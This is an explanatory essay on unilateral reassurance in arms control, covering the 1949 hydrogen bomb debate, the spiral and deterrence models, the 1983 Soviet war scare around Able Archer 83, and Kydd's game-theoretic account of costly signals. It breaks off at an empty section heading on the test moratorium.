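# Unilateral reassurance and adversary threat perception in arms control

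## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Unilateral reassurance is a step a state takes, without first negotiating an agreement, to show a rival that it does not intend to attack or dominate it. The step is usually military, such as halting a weapons programme, destroying a stock of arms, or declaring a limit and keeping to it.

The United States faced a choice of this kind in the autumn of 1949, when it had a large stock of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had just tested its first. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, asked President Truman whether the country should now develop a hydrogen bomb, the "Super", able to obliterate a hundred square miles or more. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer,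 gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years but unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. The six argued that the existing atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb. They hoped that the American example would help in "limiting the fear and arousing the hopes of mankind".

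Truman decided early in 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, so nobody knows whether renouncing it would have made Soviet leaders fear the United States less. Andrei Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb at the time, later thought it would not have. He believed Moscow would have taken an American renunciation "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed ahead in both cases. He knew the Soviet programme from inside, which gives his opinion some weight, but he was a junior physicist in 1949 and was guessing about an offer that no one made. The offer would also have come alongside less reassuring proposals, since the same General Advisory Committee report urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and doubted that the country was producing enough fissionable material.

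### The security dilemma

A state can fear a rival that means it no harm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why, and most later writers start from his explanation. A person can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states have few measures of that sort. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, whatever it intends, and this is the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships threatened every country with a coast. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but that Germany ran no corresponding risk because no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Germans, however, saw a British fleet that could seize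 their colonies and cut off their trade in any quarrel.

Jervis set out the problem with two simple games in which each of two states can hold back or arm. A security-seeking state, which arms because it fears attack, most prefers mutual restraint, then arming while its rival holds back, then both arming, and lastly holding back while its rival arms. Game theorists call this ranking the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. An aggressive state, which would exploit a rival's restraint even if it felt safe, ranks arming alone above mutual restraint, which gives the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that models of reassurance usually start from a state that does not know which ranking its rival holds.

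An invented example illustrates what reassurance could change. Suppose a security-seeking state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, a mutual build-up at 2 and being exploited at 0, and let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival's restraint. Its expected value is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from arming, so it will hold back only if *p* is above two thirds. The rival can raise *p* by persuading the state that it is likely to show restraint. The rival can also give up some of its power to do harm. If that raises the value of being exploited from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to one half. These two changes correspond to the two parts of threat perception, which is a government's belief about how likely a rival is to harm it and how badly it could. For an aggressive state, which values arming alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, arming is better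 than holding back at every value of *p*, so no amount of reassurance will make restraint its better choice in a single round.

How much a state would lose by being exploited also determines whether it can safely show restraint first. Jervis points out that a state that could survive being cheated can hold back, watch what its rival does and still have time to respond. He interprets the dispute over the hydrogen bomb this way. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

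### Two models, opposite advice

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how rivals react to each other. A 2017 teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, rivals arm out of fear. One side punishes or threatens the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and hardens its position, and the first side concludes that it was too mild. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In this model, concessions are safer because they ease some of the fear.

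In the deterrence model, rivals probe for weakness, so firmness is safer than concession. If a state makes a concession to improve its rival's behaviour, the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the state finally decides to stand firm, the rival may not believe it, and may go too far and start a war that neither side expected.

Under the spiral model, a decision by Truman to renounce the hydrogen bomb would have made the Soviet Union less afraid and given it less reason to build its own. Under the deterrence model, the same decision would have made the Soviet Union bolder and given it more to gain from challenging the United States. Whether such a concession helps or harms depends on what the rival wants and how it interprets the concession.

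The usual examples are World War I, which followed mutual threats and insecurity, and World War II, which followed British conciliation of Hitler. Jervis uses both in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), but warns in a note that neither history closely fits the model named after it. He adds that the two models are compatible in theory, since a state can promise not to attack and threaten to respond if attacked, but that their advice often conflicts in practice.

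Governments can misjudge whether a rival is acting from fear or aggression. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis quotes the exchange to show how a state that thinks its own good intentions are obvious will treat a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. British leaders made the opposite mistake with Hitler. Partly because of how they understood the First World War, they were ready to see an aggressor as an insecure state with limited grievances.

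The note from MIT OpenCourseWare lists circumstances that favour one model or the other. Concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it will assume that others know it too and see the concession as a sign of weakness. They are also riskier when the rival's claim is illegitimate, when the rival is strong, and when the concession gives it resources that help it take more. Some aggressors sincerely believe they are victims, and conciliation may be safer than firmness with them.

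The two models also leave out an important kind of rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that a state can be both greedy and insecure, so a concession could calm its fears while encouraging its ambitions. He also points out that the deterrence model makes many assumptions that deterrence theory in general does not need: a highly expansionist rival, few common interests, a rival that knows the other side is not greedy, concessions that look like weakness, and a reputation for firmness that carries over from one dispute to the next.

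Sources differ on whether the spiral model requires misperception. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) use the term only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treat spirals that come from real competition for security separately. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model, since states that want only security can end up competing without misreading each other. The difference matters because a state trying to reassure a rival may need only to provide evidence of its aims if the rival has misjudged them, but has to change the weapons themselves if the rival fears what a later government could do with them.

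### What counts as unilateral reassurance

The parties to a negotiated treaty agree on terms before either has to act, and they often agree on verification too, meaning how each will check that the other has complied. A state takes a unilateral step before any such agreement. The step is still unilateral if the state invites a response, as long as it acts without waiting for one. The six scientists who wanted an unqualified renunciation in 1949 were proposing a unilateral step. A renunciation that depended on the Soviet response would have been closer to a treaty offer.

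Appeasement means conceding what a rival demands, often under threat. In unilateral reassurance, the offering state chooses what to give up. This distinction matters for the deterrence model, in which the harm comes from a rival's belief that it forced the concession. A rival has less reason to believe this when nobody demanded the step. But rivals do not always agree with the offering state about whether a step was voluntary. A government that gives up a weapon in the middle of a crisis, after months of denunciation from the other side, may have trouble convincing anyone that it acted freely.

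Allies want different assurances than adversaries do. The National Interest's *America's Delicate Dance Between Deterrence and Assurance* notes that the United States usually promises its allies that it will do something and its adversaries that it will not. Blankenship's dissertation on alliances lists the ordinary ways of reassuring an ally: stationing troops abroad, visiting, and making public statements of support. Troops stationed to reassure an ally may well frighten a rival across the border.

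Every threat also contains an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. Yoder treats such assurances as part of coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to look as unyielding as possible on the disputed issue. In reassurance, by contrast, a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's. A government may need to do both with the same rival at about the same time, on different issues.

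*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines unilateral initiatives as measures that a state or group of states takes to reduce or eliminate arms without necessarily demanding anything in return. States take them to save money, to quiet protest at home, to build a leader's legacy or to put pressure on an adversary. Such a measure is unilateral reassurance only to the extent that it aims to change what a rival believes about the state's intentions, although a measure with other aims may reassure by accident.

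### Four possible results

When a state makes an offer, its rival may become less afraid. The rival may reciprocate by making a matching concession, or it may take the gain and do nothing. It may also lower its estimate of the offering state's resolve, meaning that state's willingness to accept losses or fight for what it wants.

A government's fear of a rival and its estimate of that rival's resolve are beliefs, and they do not determine whether it reciprocates a concession or does nothing. A government that is just as frightened as before may match a concession because it was going to scrap the weapon anyway. Another may feel safer, lose interest in arms control, and keep every missile it has. Glaser's greedy and insecure state could come to fear its rival less and, at the same time, think it less resolved. If the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb, Soviet leaders might have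 concluded that it had no plan to attack them, that it would also give way over Berlin, and that they should go ahead with their own bomb. Anyone who counts only matching concessions would call that a failure and miss the drop in fear.

### Why the stronger side's offers are the harder test

The stronger state is often best placed to move first because it has the margin of safety that Jervis describes. But it is also harder to believe, because it can usually still do great damage after its concession. Without a hydrogen bomb, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs, and the six scientists counted on that. If a concession barely changes the stronger state's power to do harm, the rival can become less afraid only by changing its beliefs about that state's aims, and giving up something the state can easily spare reveals little about them.

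Jervis adds that a state made safe by superior power can exploit others from that position. It has less to lose if cooperation breaks down, so others have little leverage over its behaviour, and the vulnerable ones arm. The stronger state still has a reason to reassure them as long as their arming harms it. Yoder treats this as a general condition for reassurance. If the rival could not protect itself in ways that harmed the state, the state would do better to look tough and demand more.

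The arguments differ on when a concession makes a state look dangerously weak. Jervis holds that a retreat that would seem normal for a small power makes a large one look weak and invites predators. The teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that the danger depends on the rival's strength, because a weak rival is less likely to think its own threats produced the concession. Neither source counts cases. Both can be right if the weaker rival does not infer weakness from the concession but a third country watching does.

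### Speed, flexibility and weak checking

A government can act alone far faster than it can negotiate. It can also tailor its actions to its own forces, which helps when two rivals have such different arsenals that no common ceiling would suit both. Bidgood and Revill consider speed and flexibility the main advantages of unilateral initiatives, and think they are most useful when distrust has made joint action temporarily impossible.

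Verification of a unilateral limit is weak because no agreement gives the rival the right to inspect. The rival must rely on its satellites and other intelligence, although the state making the offer can choose to show evidence of its restraint. The rival has no obligation to respond, and governments have often dismissed such offers as propaganda. The state that set the limit can also easily lift it.

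The moratorium that Russia declared in 2019 on deploying intermediate-range missiles had ended by March 2026. In an annex to the study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich blames the failure of such measures mostly on the lack of reciprocation, but he credits this one with somewhat slowing the arms race in Europe. Russia also said it would respect the limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, for at least a year after the treaty expired in February 2026. A month after the expiry, as far as Stefanovich could tell, that restraint was holding to some extent.

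## How one can tell that an adversary's fear has fallen: the Soviet war scare of the 1980s

Outside analysts can often check whether a state is keeping to a limit it has set itself, but they have much more difficulty finding out whether its rival has become less afraid as a result. The Soviet Union in the 1980s is a good test case. Many historians believe that Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack in the autumn of 1983, and that President Reagan softened his tone partly because he learned of their fear. Others have since studied East European archives and interviews with retired Soviet officials, and some of them doubt there was a war scare at all.

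### Intention, capability and timing

A government's fear of a rival depends on what it thinks the rival wants, what the rival could do, and how soon it expects the rival to act, and these beliefs can change separately. In July 1981 Yurii Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told the East German security chief Erich Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was unwilling to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to make the Soviet Union give way without a fight. The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, quotes the conversation from the files of the Stasi, Mielke's ministry.

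Andropov saw the United States as hostile and increasingly powerful, but he did not expect it to attack soon. Such lasting hostility is common between rivals. A state that fears imminent war also believes that its rival is willing to attack and may be about to. Armed forces can routinely plan for the worst case without holding either belief, because they prepare for attacks they consider unlikely.

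In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet General Staff showed the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, what its computer models predicted after an American first strike, which was 80 million dead and 85 per cent of industry destroyed. It then gave him a button to press that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really just an exercise. General Andrian Danilevich, who was standing close by, described the scene in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a Pentagon-funded set of interviews with Soviet and American planners. Brezhnev was plainly terrified of nuclear war, but Danilevich also said that no crisis in the 1970s was serious enough to make the General Staff even contemplate using nuclear weapons.

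Different forms of reassurance affect different beliefs. A conciliatory speech can change what a rival thinks the other side wants, and advance notice of an exercise can persuade it that no attack is coming that week. Either measure does little to reassure a rival that mainly fears what a later government could do with the weapons.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence is usually what leaders told one another in private at the time, because they had less reason to posture and historians can compare their statements from month to month. But leaders still adjust what they say to allies and visitors. In June 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war could come through miscalculation. He may have believed it, but he also knew that Harriman would pass it on. The private record also has large gaps. Miles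 relied heavily on the files of Moscow's allies because scholars have never had general access to the KGB's.

Orders to intelligence services come next as evidence, because they show what leaders wanted to know. Leaders who ask for signs of a coming attack must think one possible, though perhaps unlikely. The orders themselves also produce alarming reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that KGB posts abroad had to send in alarming information even when they did not believe it.

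Alert levels are the most useful evidence about timing. A government that expects an attack within days has strong reasons to ready its forces and will accept the expense and the risk of accidents. But forces also go on alert to practise, or to show a rival that they are watching.

Procurement changes slowly and has too many causes to be a good measure of fear. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet build-up of the mid-1970s came mainly from a wish to get ahead of the Americans, without careful analysis of what the weapons were for. Another General Staff officer, Gelii Batenin, said that the defence minister, Dmitrii Ustinov, wanted party bodies and industrialists to decide which weapons to build and how many. Estimates of the threat could also serve as a pretext. Sergei Blagovolin, a researcher at a Moscow institute, worked around 1971 on a study which found that the United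 States, once mobilized, could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. He told Hines and colleagues that officials used these estimates to justify Soviet arms programmes through the 1970s and 1980s.

Retired officials can describe motives and moods that nobody wrote down, but they also forget and protect their reputations. Many Soviet interviewees disliked tape recorders, and early in the project several were far from convinced that the Cold War was over. Some published records are summaries an interviewer wrote from memory.

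Public speeches are the weakest evidence of how afraid Soviet leaders were. In 1983 the Soviet government was campaigning to stop the United States from basing new missiles in Western Europe, so it had good reason to sound frightened whether or not it was.

### RYaN and the search for warning signs

According to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, a speech by Andropov shows that from 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and they also had reason to worry because the United States was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives American estimates that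 land-based missiles carried 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980, compared with 24 per cent of American ones. Half of the American warheads were on submarines, which are hard to find. In March 1983 Reagan added the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defence. Soviet planners could now imagine an American first strike that destroyed most of their missiles and a shield that stopped the rest.

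The KGB drew up a long list of things that might happen in the West before an attack. Officials might leave dinners abruptly, government car parks might be unusually full, and there might be large blood drives. Museums might close to move their collections to safety, and farmers might slaughter their livestock in large numbers.

Miles argues that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983, when accounts of the war scare usually have it sounding the alarm. His evidence on this point is strong. The KGB housed RYaN in a research institute and aimed to have computers sift large amounts of intelligence. Some KGB posts abroad did not receive their first instructions until February 1983. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly caused the panic, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".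 Markus Wolf, the Stasi's own head of foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time. The services did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

RYaN also continued long after relations had improved. Soviet and East German officers were still discussing how it should work in August 1984, seven months after Reagan changed his tone, and the Stasi wrote up a list of warning signs that November. The KGB closed it only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is much more likely that the programme went on because it had staff, plans and partners than because Soviet fear was still growing in 1986 and outlasted the fall of the Berlin Wall. If so, RYaN is poor evidence either that the Soviets panicked in 1983 or that reassurance failed.

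### Able Archer 83

The autumn of 1983 was tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States invaded Grenada. The new American missiles were due in Europe by the end of the year. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with an all-out nuclear attack.

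The 1983 version changed the message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, according to a British intelligence summary reprinted by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes secret government records. Either change might have unsettled Soviet listeners. But to make the exercise less alarming and show that it was only a rehearsal, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it. Miles reports this but cites no Soviet document that mentions their absence.

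During the exercise, American signals intelligence detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert. He grew more worried about the episode over time, and when he retired in January 1989 he circulated a memorandum about how badly it could have ended. The State Department published the memorandum in its official history in 2021 and later deleted it.

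The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, took up Perroots's warning. In a February 1990 report based on more than 75 interviews, it concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It also criticised the intelligence agencies, which had concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But the board said only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise hid an attack, and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

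Miles thinks the board was wrong, and first questions its sources. The story of a near-war comes largely from Gordievsky, who remembered seeing an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram, and a KGB officer who was serving in Washington did not recall such a telegram. The other evidence for the scare is nearly all American or British, so it mainly shows what Western officials thought the Soviets believed.

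His own case rests on what Soviet leaders did. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. On 24 November it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another stray foreign aircraft. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member close to Andropov, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Andropov was gravely ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his bedside. Rainer Rupp, a spy for Moscow's allies at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war.

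Some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, something frightened commanders would hardly have done. But elsewhere he dates the nuclear phase to 7 to 11 November, which would mean that the alert overlapped with it. He quotes an East German assessment that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the world, but East German officers wrote the assessment before the exercise, so it could not account for anything that surprised them during it. He also cites the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report as false, and the General Staff agreed at once. That could mean they did not expect an attack, or only that they did not trust a system that had been running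 for about a year.

Some evidence from within the Soviet military supports the other side. According to an analysis published in a confidential General Staff journal in February 1984, NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that it was hard to tell training from preparation for "large-scale aggression". The journal was written for Soviet officers, so this was not propaganda aimed at the West, although military journals everywhere urge their readers to be vigilant. Two senior CIA officials who replied to Perroots also accepted that Soviet air forces in Central Europe had gone to "an abnormally high alert posture", which is hard to reconcile with Miles's view that the Soviet response was not unusual.

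The interviews describe high tension but not panic. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that he vividly remembered "great tension" in 1983, but that there had never been a war scare in the General Staff and nobody there saw an immediate threat of a nuclear strike. He added that the General Staff had thought war was becoming more likely between 1980 and 1985, though it expected any war to stay conventional. Batenin could not recall a tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, said, "War was not considered imminent." He dismissed Gordievsky's account as self-serving, arguing that the General Staff would not have told a KGB officer its secrets. But if the two organisations shared so little, his testimony is weak evidence of how worried the KGB was.

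The statements of Anatolii Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, show how hard such testimony can be to interpret. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders never expected an American Pearl Harbor. Yet *La “1983 Soviet War Scare” vue par la CIA (II)*, a French-language website's reprint of a CIA study, describes a 1995 television interview in which the interviewer asked Dobrynin whether Andropov had really believed in a possible first strike. Dobrynin told him to draw his own conclusions from Andropov's telegrams to KGB stations abroad.

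Much of the disagreement is about timing. Miles agrees that Soviet leaders feared American superiority and what it might lead to. This is close to the board's firmest claim about the leadership, which was that some members thought the United States was seeking an advantage so great that it might be tempted to attack. The evidence suggests that the Politburo did not expect an attack in November 1983, but it doesn't settle how frightened some air force and intelligence officers were.

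### Whether Reagan's words made a difference

Reagan came to believe that the fear was real. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them. Robert McFarlane, then his national security adviser, remembered him as more sceptical, and said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to influence him. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

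In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for a better working relationship with Moscow and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, getting to know an American couple. In his State of the Union address later that month, he told the Soviet people that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." That September he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. In January 1985 Gromyko and Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to restart talks on nuclear arms, which the Soviets had left when the first new American missiles reached Europe.

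A hostile president could have given the speeches as easily as a peaceful one. American weapons programmes went on as before. More cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles arrived in Europe, and work continued on SDI and on the accurate new missiles that worried Soviet planners most. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that American policy never became less competitive. The administration described its own new weapons as stabilizing while it tried to use the talks to cut the heavy land-based missiles on which the Soviet Union relied. A Soviet analyst who compared the speeches with the programmes had good reason to discount the speeches.

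By March 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises, a more practical form of reassurance. Such warnings would have directly addressed Soviet fears about timing, and Soviet observers could have checked them against events.

The return to talks was reciprocation of a sort, but it does not show that Soviet leaders had become less afraid. They had wanted better relations before Reagan changed his tone. Andropov called for them as soon as he took office in November 1982, and his briefing papers for a meeting with Bush and Shultz that month described an improvement as entirely possible. Even if Soviet leaders were still afraid, they had a strong reason to negotiate, since a treaty was the easiest way to limit SDI. The American diplomat James Goodby, who worked on the missile question in those years, recalls that Shultz saw West Germany's decision to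 accept the Pershing II as the turning point of the Cold War, because it proved to Moscow that threats would not divide NATO. In Shultz's view, firmness brought the Soviets back to the table, much as the deterrence model predicts. The missiles and the speeches came within about two months of each other, so we cannot tell from their timing which mattered more.

Goodby gives more credit to the speeches. He thinks Reagan's words on nuclear war must have seemed "like manna from heaven" to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, and the two leaders did put the sentence into their joint statement at Geneva that November. But he is guessing at Gorbachev's reaction and is not even sure that Gorbachev heard or read the address when Reagan gave it. Some Soviet specialists also doubted that what Reagan in particular said or did mattered much. In Moscow, experts on the United States wrote in a March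 1985 memorandum that a second Carter administration would have followed the same policy towards the Soviet Union as Reagan had. If many officials thought so, a friendlier Reagan gave them little reason to relax.

Soviet fear may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to American statements. The Soviet leader changed twice between January 1984 and March 1985, and Gorbachev brought his own ideas about security and made large concessions. Time alone may also have helped, because the exercise ended without an attack and months passed after the Pershing II missiles arrived without the United States firing them.

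A historian trying to separate these explanations would want private assessments by the same Soviet leader from before and after January 1984, but Andropov died less than four weeks after the speech. Gromyko is the best substitute, because he was foreign minister throughout and had met Reagan. In January 1985, when he and Shultz agreed to restart the talks, he told Shultz that the threat from SDI was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

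## How costly a concession must be to be believed: Gorbachev, 1985 to 1988

Game theorists call speeches like Reagan's in January 1984 cheap talk, because a hostile president could also have given them. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating, so a rival can learn something about the state's aims from it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when such signals can reassure a rival in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and developed the theory in a book five years later. He applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions after 1985 eventually persuaded many Western officials that the Soviet Union no longer meant to expand.

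Gorbachev led the weaker side, with an economy much smaller than the American one and falling further behind. But the Soviet Union had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, and in 1983 Reagan had spoken of its "present margin of superiority", so Western governments still saw it as a dangerous rival. Gorbachev's record can show whether concessions change minds, but similar concessions from a stronger state may be received differently.

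### What a concession has to cost

In Kydd's theory, a state's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to the rival being security-seeking rather than aggressive. The state revises its trust after seeing whether the rival makes a concession, then decides whether to cooperate. Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

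Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating with a security-seeking rival is worth 10 to a state, cooperating with an aggressive one is worth −20, and refusing is worth 0. If the state's trust, *p*, is the probability it assigns to the rival being security-seeking, the expected value of cooperation is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. The state's trust starts at 0.4, so it refuses.

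The rival can now give up a weapon, or half of its stock of that weapon. An aggressive rival would gain more than a peaceful one from winning the state's trust, because it could exploit that trust. It would also lose more by giving up the weapon, because it plans to use it.

| | Security-seeking rival | Aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning trust | 8 | 10 |
| Cost of the full concession | 3 | 12 |
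| Net gain from the full concession | 5 | −2 |
| Cost of half the concession | 1.5 | 6 |
| Net gain from half, if it wins trust | 6.5 | 4 |

Only a security-seeking rival would make the full concession, so a state that sees this concession can raise its trust from 0.4 to 1 and cooperate.

Giving up half the weapon would not win the state's trust. If it did, both aggressive and security-seeking rivals would do it, so the state would learn nothing from it. The state's trust would stay at 0.4, and it would keep refusing. Even a security-seeking rival would then have no reason to give up half the weapon, because it would lose 1.5 and gain nothing. With these numbers, a rival has to give up more than five sixths of the weapon to make a concession that an aggressive rival would be unwilling to make.

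Real concessions rarely separate the two types so completely. Suppose that 3 in 10 aggressive states would give up the whole weapon anyway, perhaps because they could no longer afford it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, trust after the concession is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 0.69, which is just enough for cooperation. If 4 in 10 would give it up, trust reaches only 0.63 and the state still refuses to cooperate. A concession can therefore reassure even if some aggressive states would make it, as long as their share is small enough.

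Outsiders do not know these numbers, so the rival has to guess how much an aggressive government would have minded losing what was conceded, whether that was tanks or the chips used to train AI models.

### Stakes that are neither too low nor too high

Kydd's own model is more demanding because both states are uncertain and choose at the same time. They play two rounds and see each other's first move before making the second. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. Each state gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone. A security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while an aggressive state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its rival. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round compared with the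 second.

Let *t* be each state's initial trust in the other. An aggressive state that cooperates in the first round gives up α whatever its rival does, since it gets α instead of 2α if the rival cooperates and −α instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. In return, with probability *t*, it can exploit a trusting rival in the second round and gain 2. So it won't cooperate in the first round if α is more than 2*t*.

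If a security-seeking state cooperates in the first round and its rival is also security-seeking, it gains α in that round and 2 in the second. If the rival is aggressive, it loses α. It will therefore cooperate as long as *t*(α + 2) is at least (1 − *t*)α, where *t* is the probability that the rival is security-seeking. If *t* is one third, the first move reveals a state's type when α is between two thirds and 2. When α is lower, aggressive states will sometimes cooperate at first so that they can exploit their rivals later. When α is higher, security-seeking states will not risk cooperating.

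A suitable value of α exists for any *t* above zero, and Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range is very narrow when *t* is small. If *t* is one tenth, α must lie between 0.20 and 0.25. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that governments can solve it. Gorbachev could hardly have calculated how many missiles would fall within such a range, and American officials could not have known whether he had got it right.

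Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired the players at random and made each one security-seeking or aggressive by setting the sums of money that player could win. The players knew their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that their partner was security-seeking. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

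Raising the stakes of the first round had much the effect Kydd had expected. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much as the second. The other players' trust rose more after a riskier move. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

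But players cooperated far less often than the model predicts. When initial trust was one third, two security-seeking players failed to cooperate in 60 to 80 per cent of games, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes this result stronger evidence against Kydd's model. Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor substitute for governments, which have years to watch each other and can explain what they are doing. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a well-chosen concession can overcome any amount of distrust.

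### Honest states pay too

In the worked example, the security-seeking rival also lost 3 by making its concession. Yoder argues that losses of this kind make reassurance harder than showing resolve in a crisis. A leader who will fight can threaten to do so in public, so that voters will punish any retreat. Political scientists call this tying hands. It does no harm to a leader who will not retreat, but it is dangerous for one who is bluffing. Cutting the army, however, immediately weakens the country against its other enemies as well as the rival, whatever the leader's aims.

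Even a security-seeking state will keep its weapons if giving them up would sacrifice too much. Suppose the rival in the example had a second hostile neighbour, making the weapon worth 9 to it instead of 3. It would not give up the weapon to gain trust worth 8, and nobody could then tell it from an aggressive state. It might offer a smaller concession, but an aggressive state could make the same offer.

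A leader could try to commit himself to restraint by promising it in public, but voters seldom punish a leader for being tougher on an enemy than he promised. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or did not punish them at all. Promises of restraint also have to hold for many years and bind later leaders, whereas a crisis is often over within weeks.

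Because the Soviet Union was in decline, Gorbachev had an advantage over the leader of a rising state. Yoder points out that a rising state has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it intends to do later, so its rivals discount its good behaviour. Rivals have less reason to worry about the future aims of a declining state. Some Americans still suspected that Gorbachev was only trying to gain time for a recovery.

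### The test moratorium

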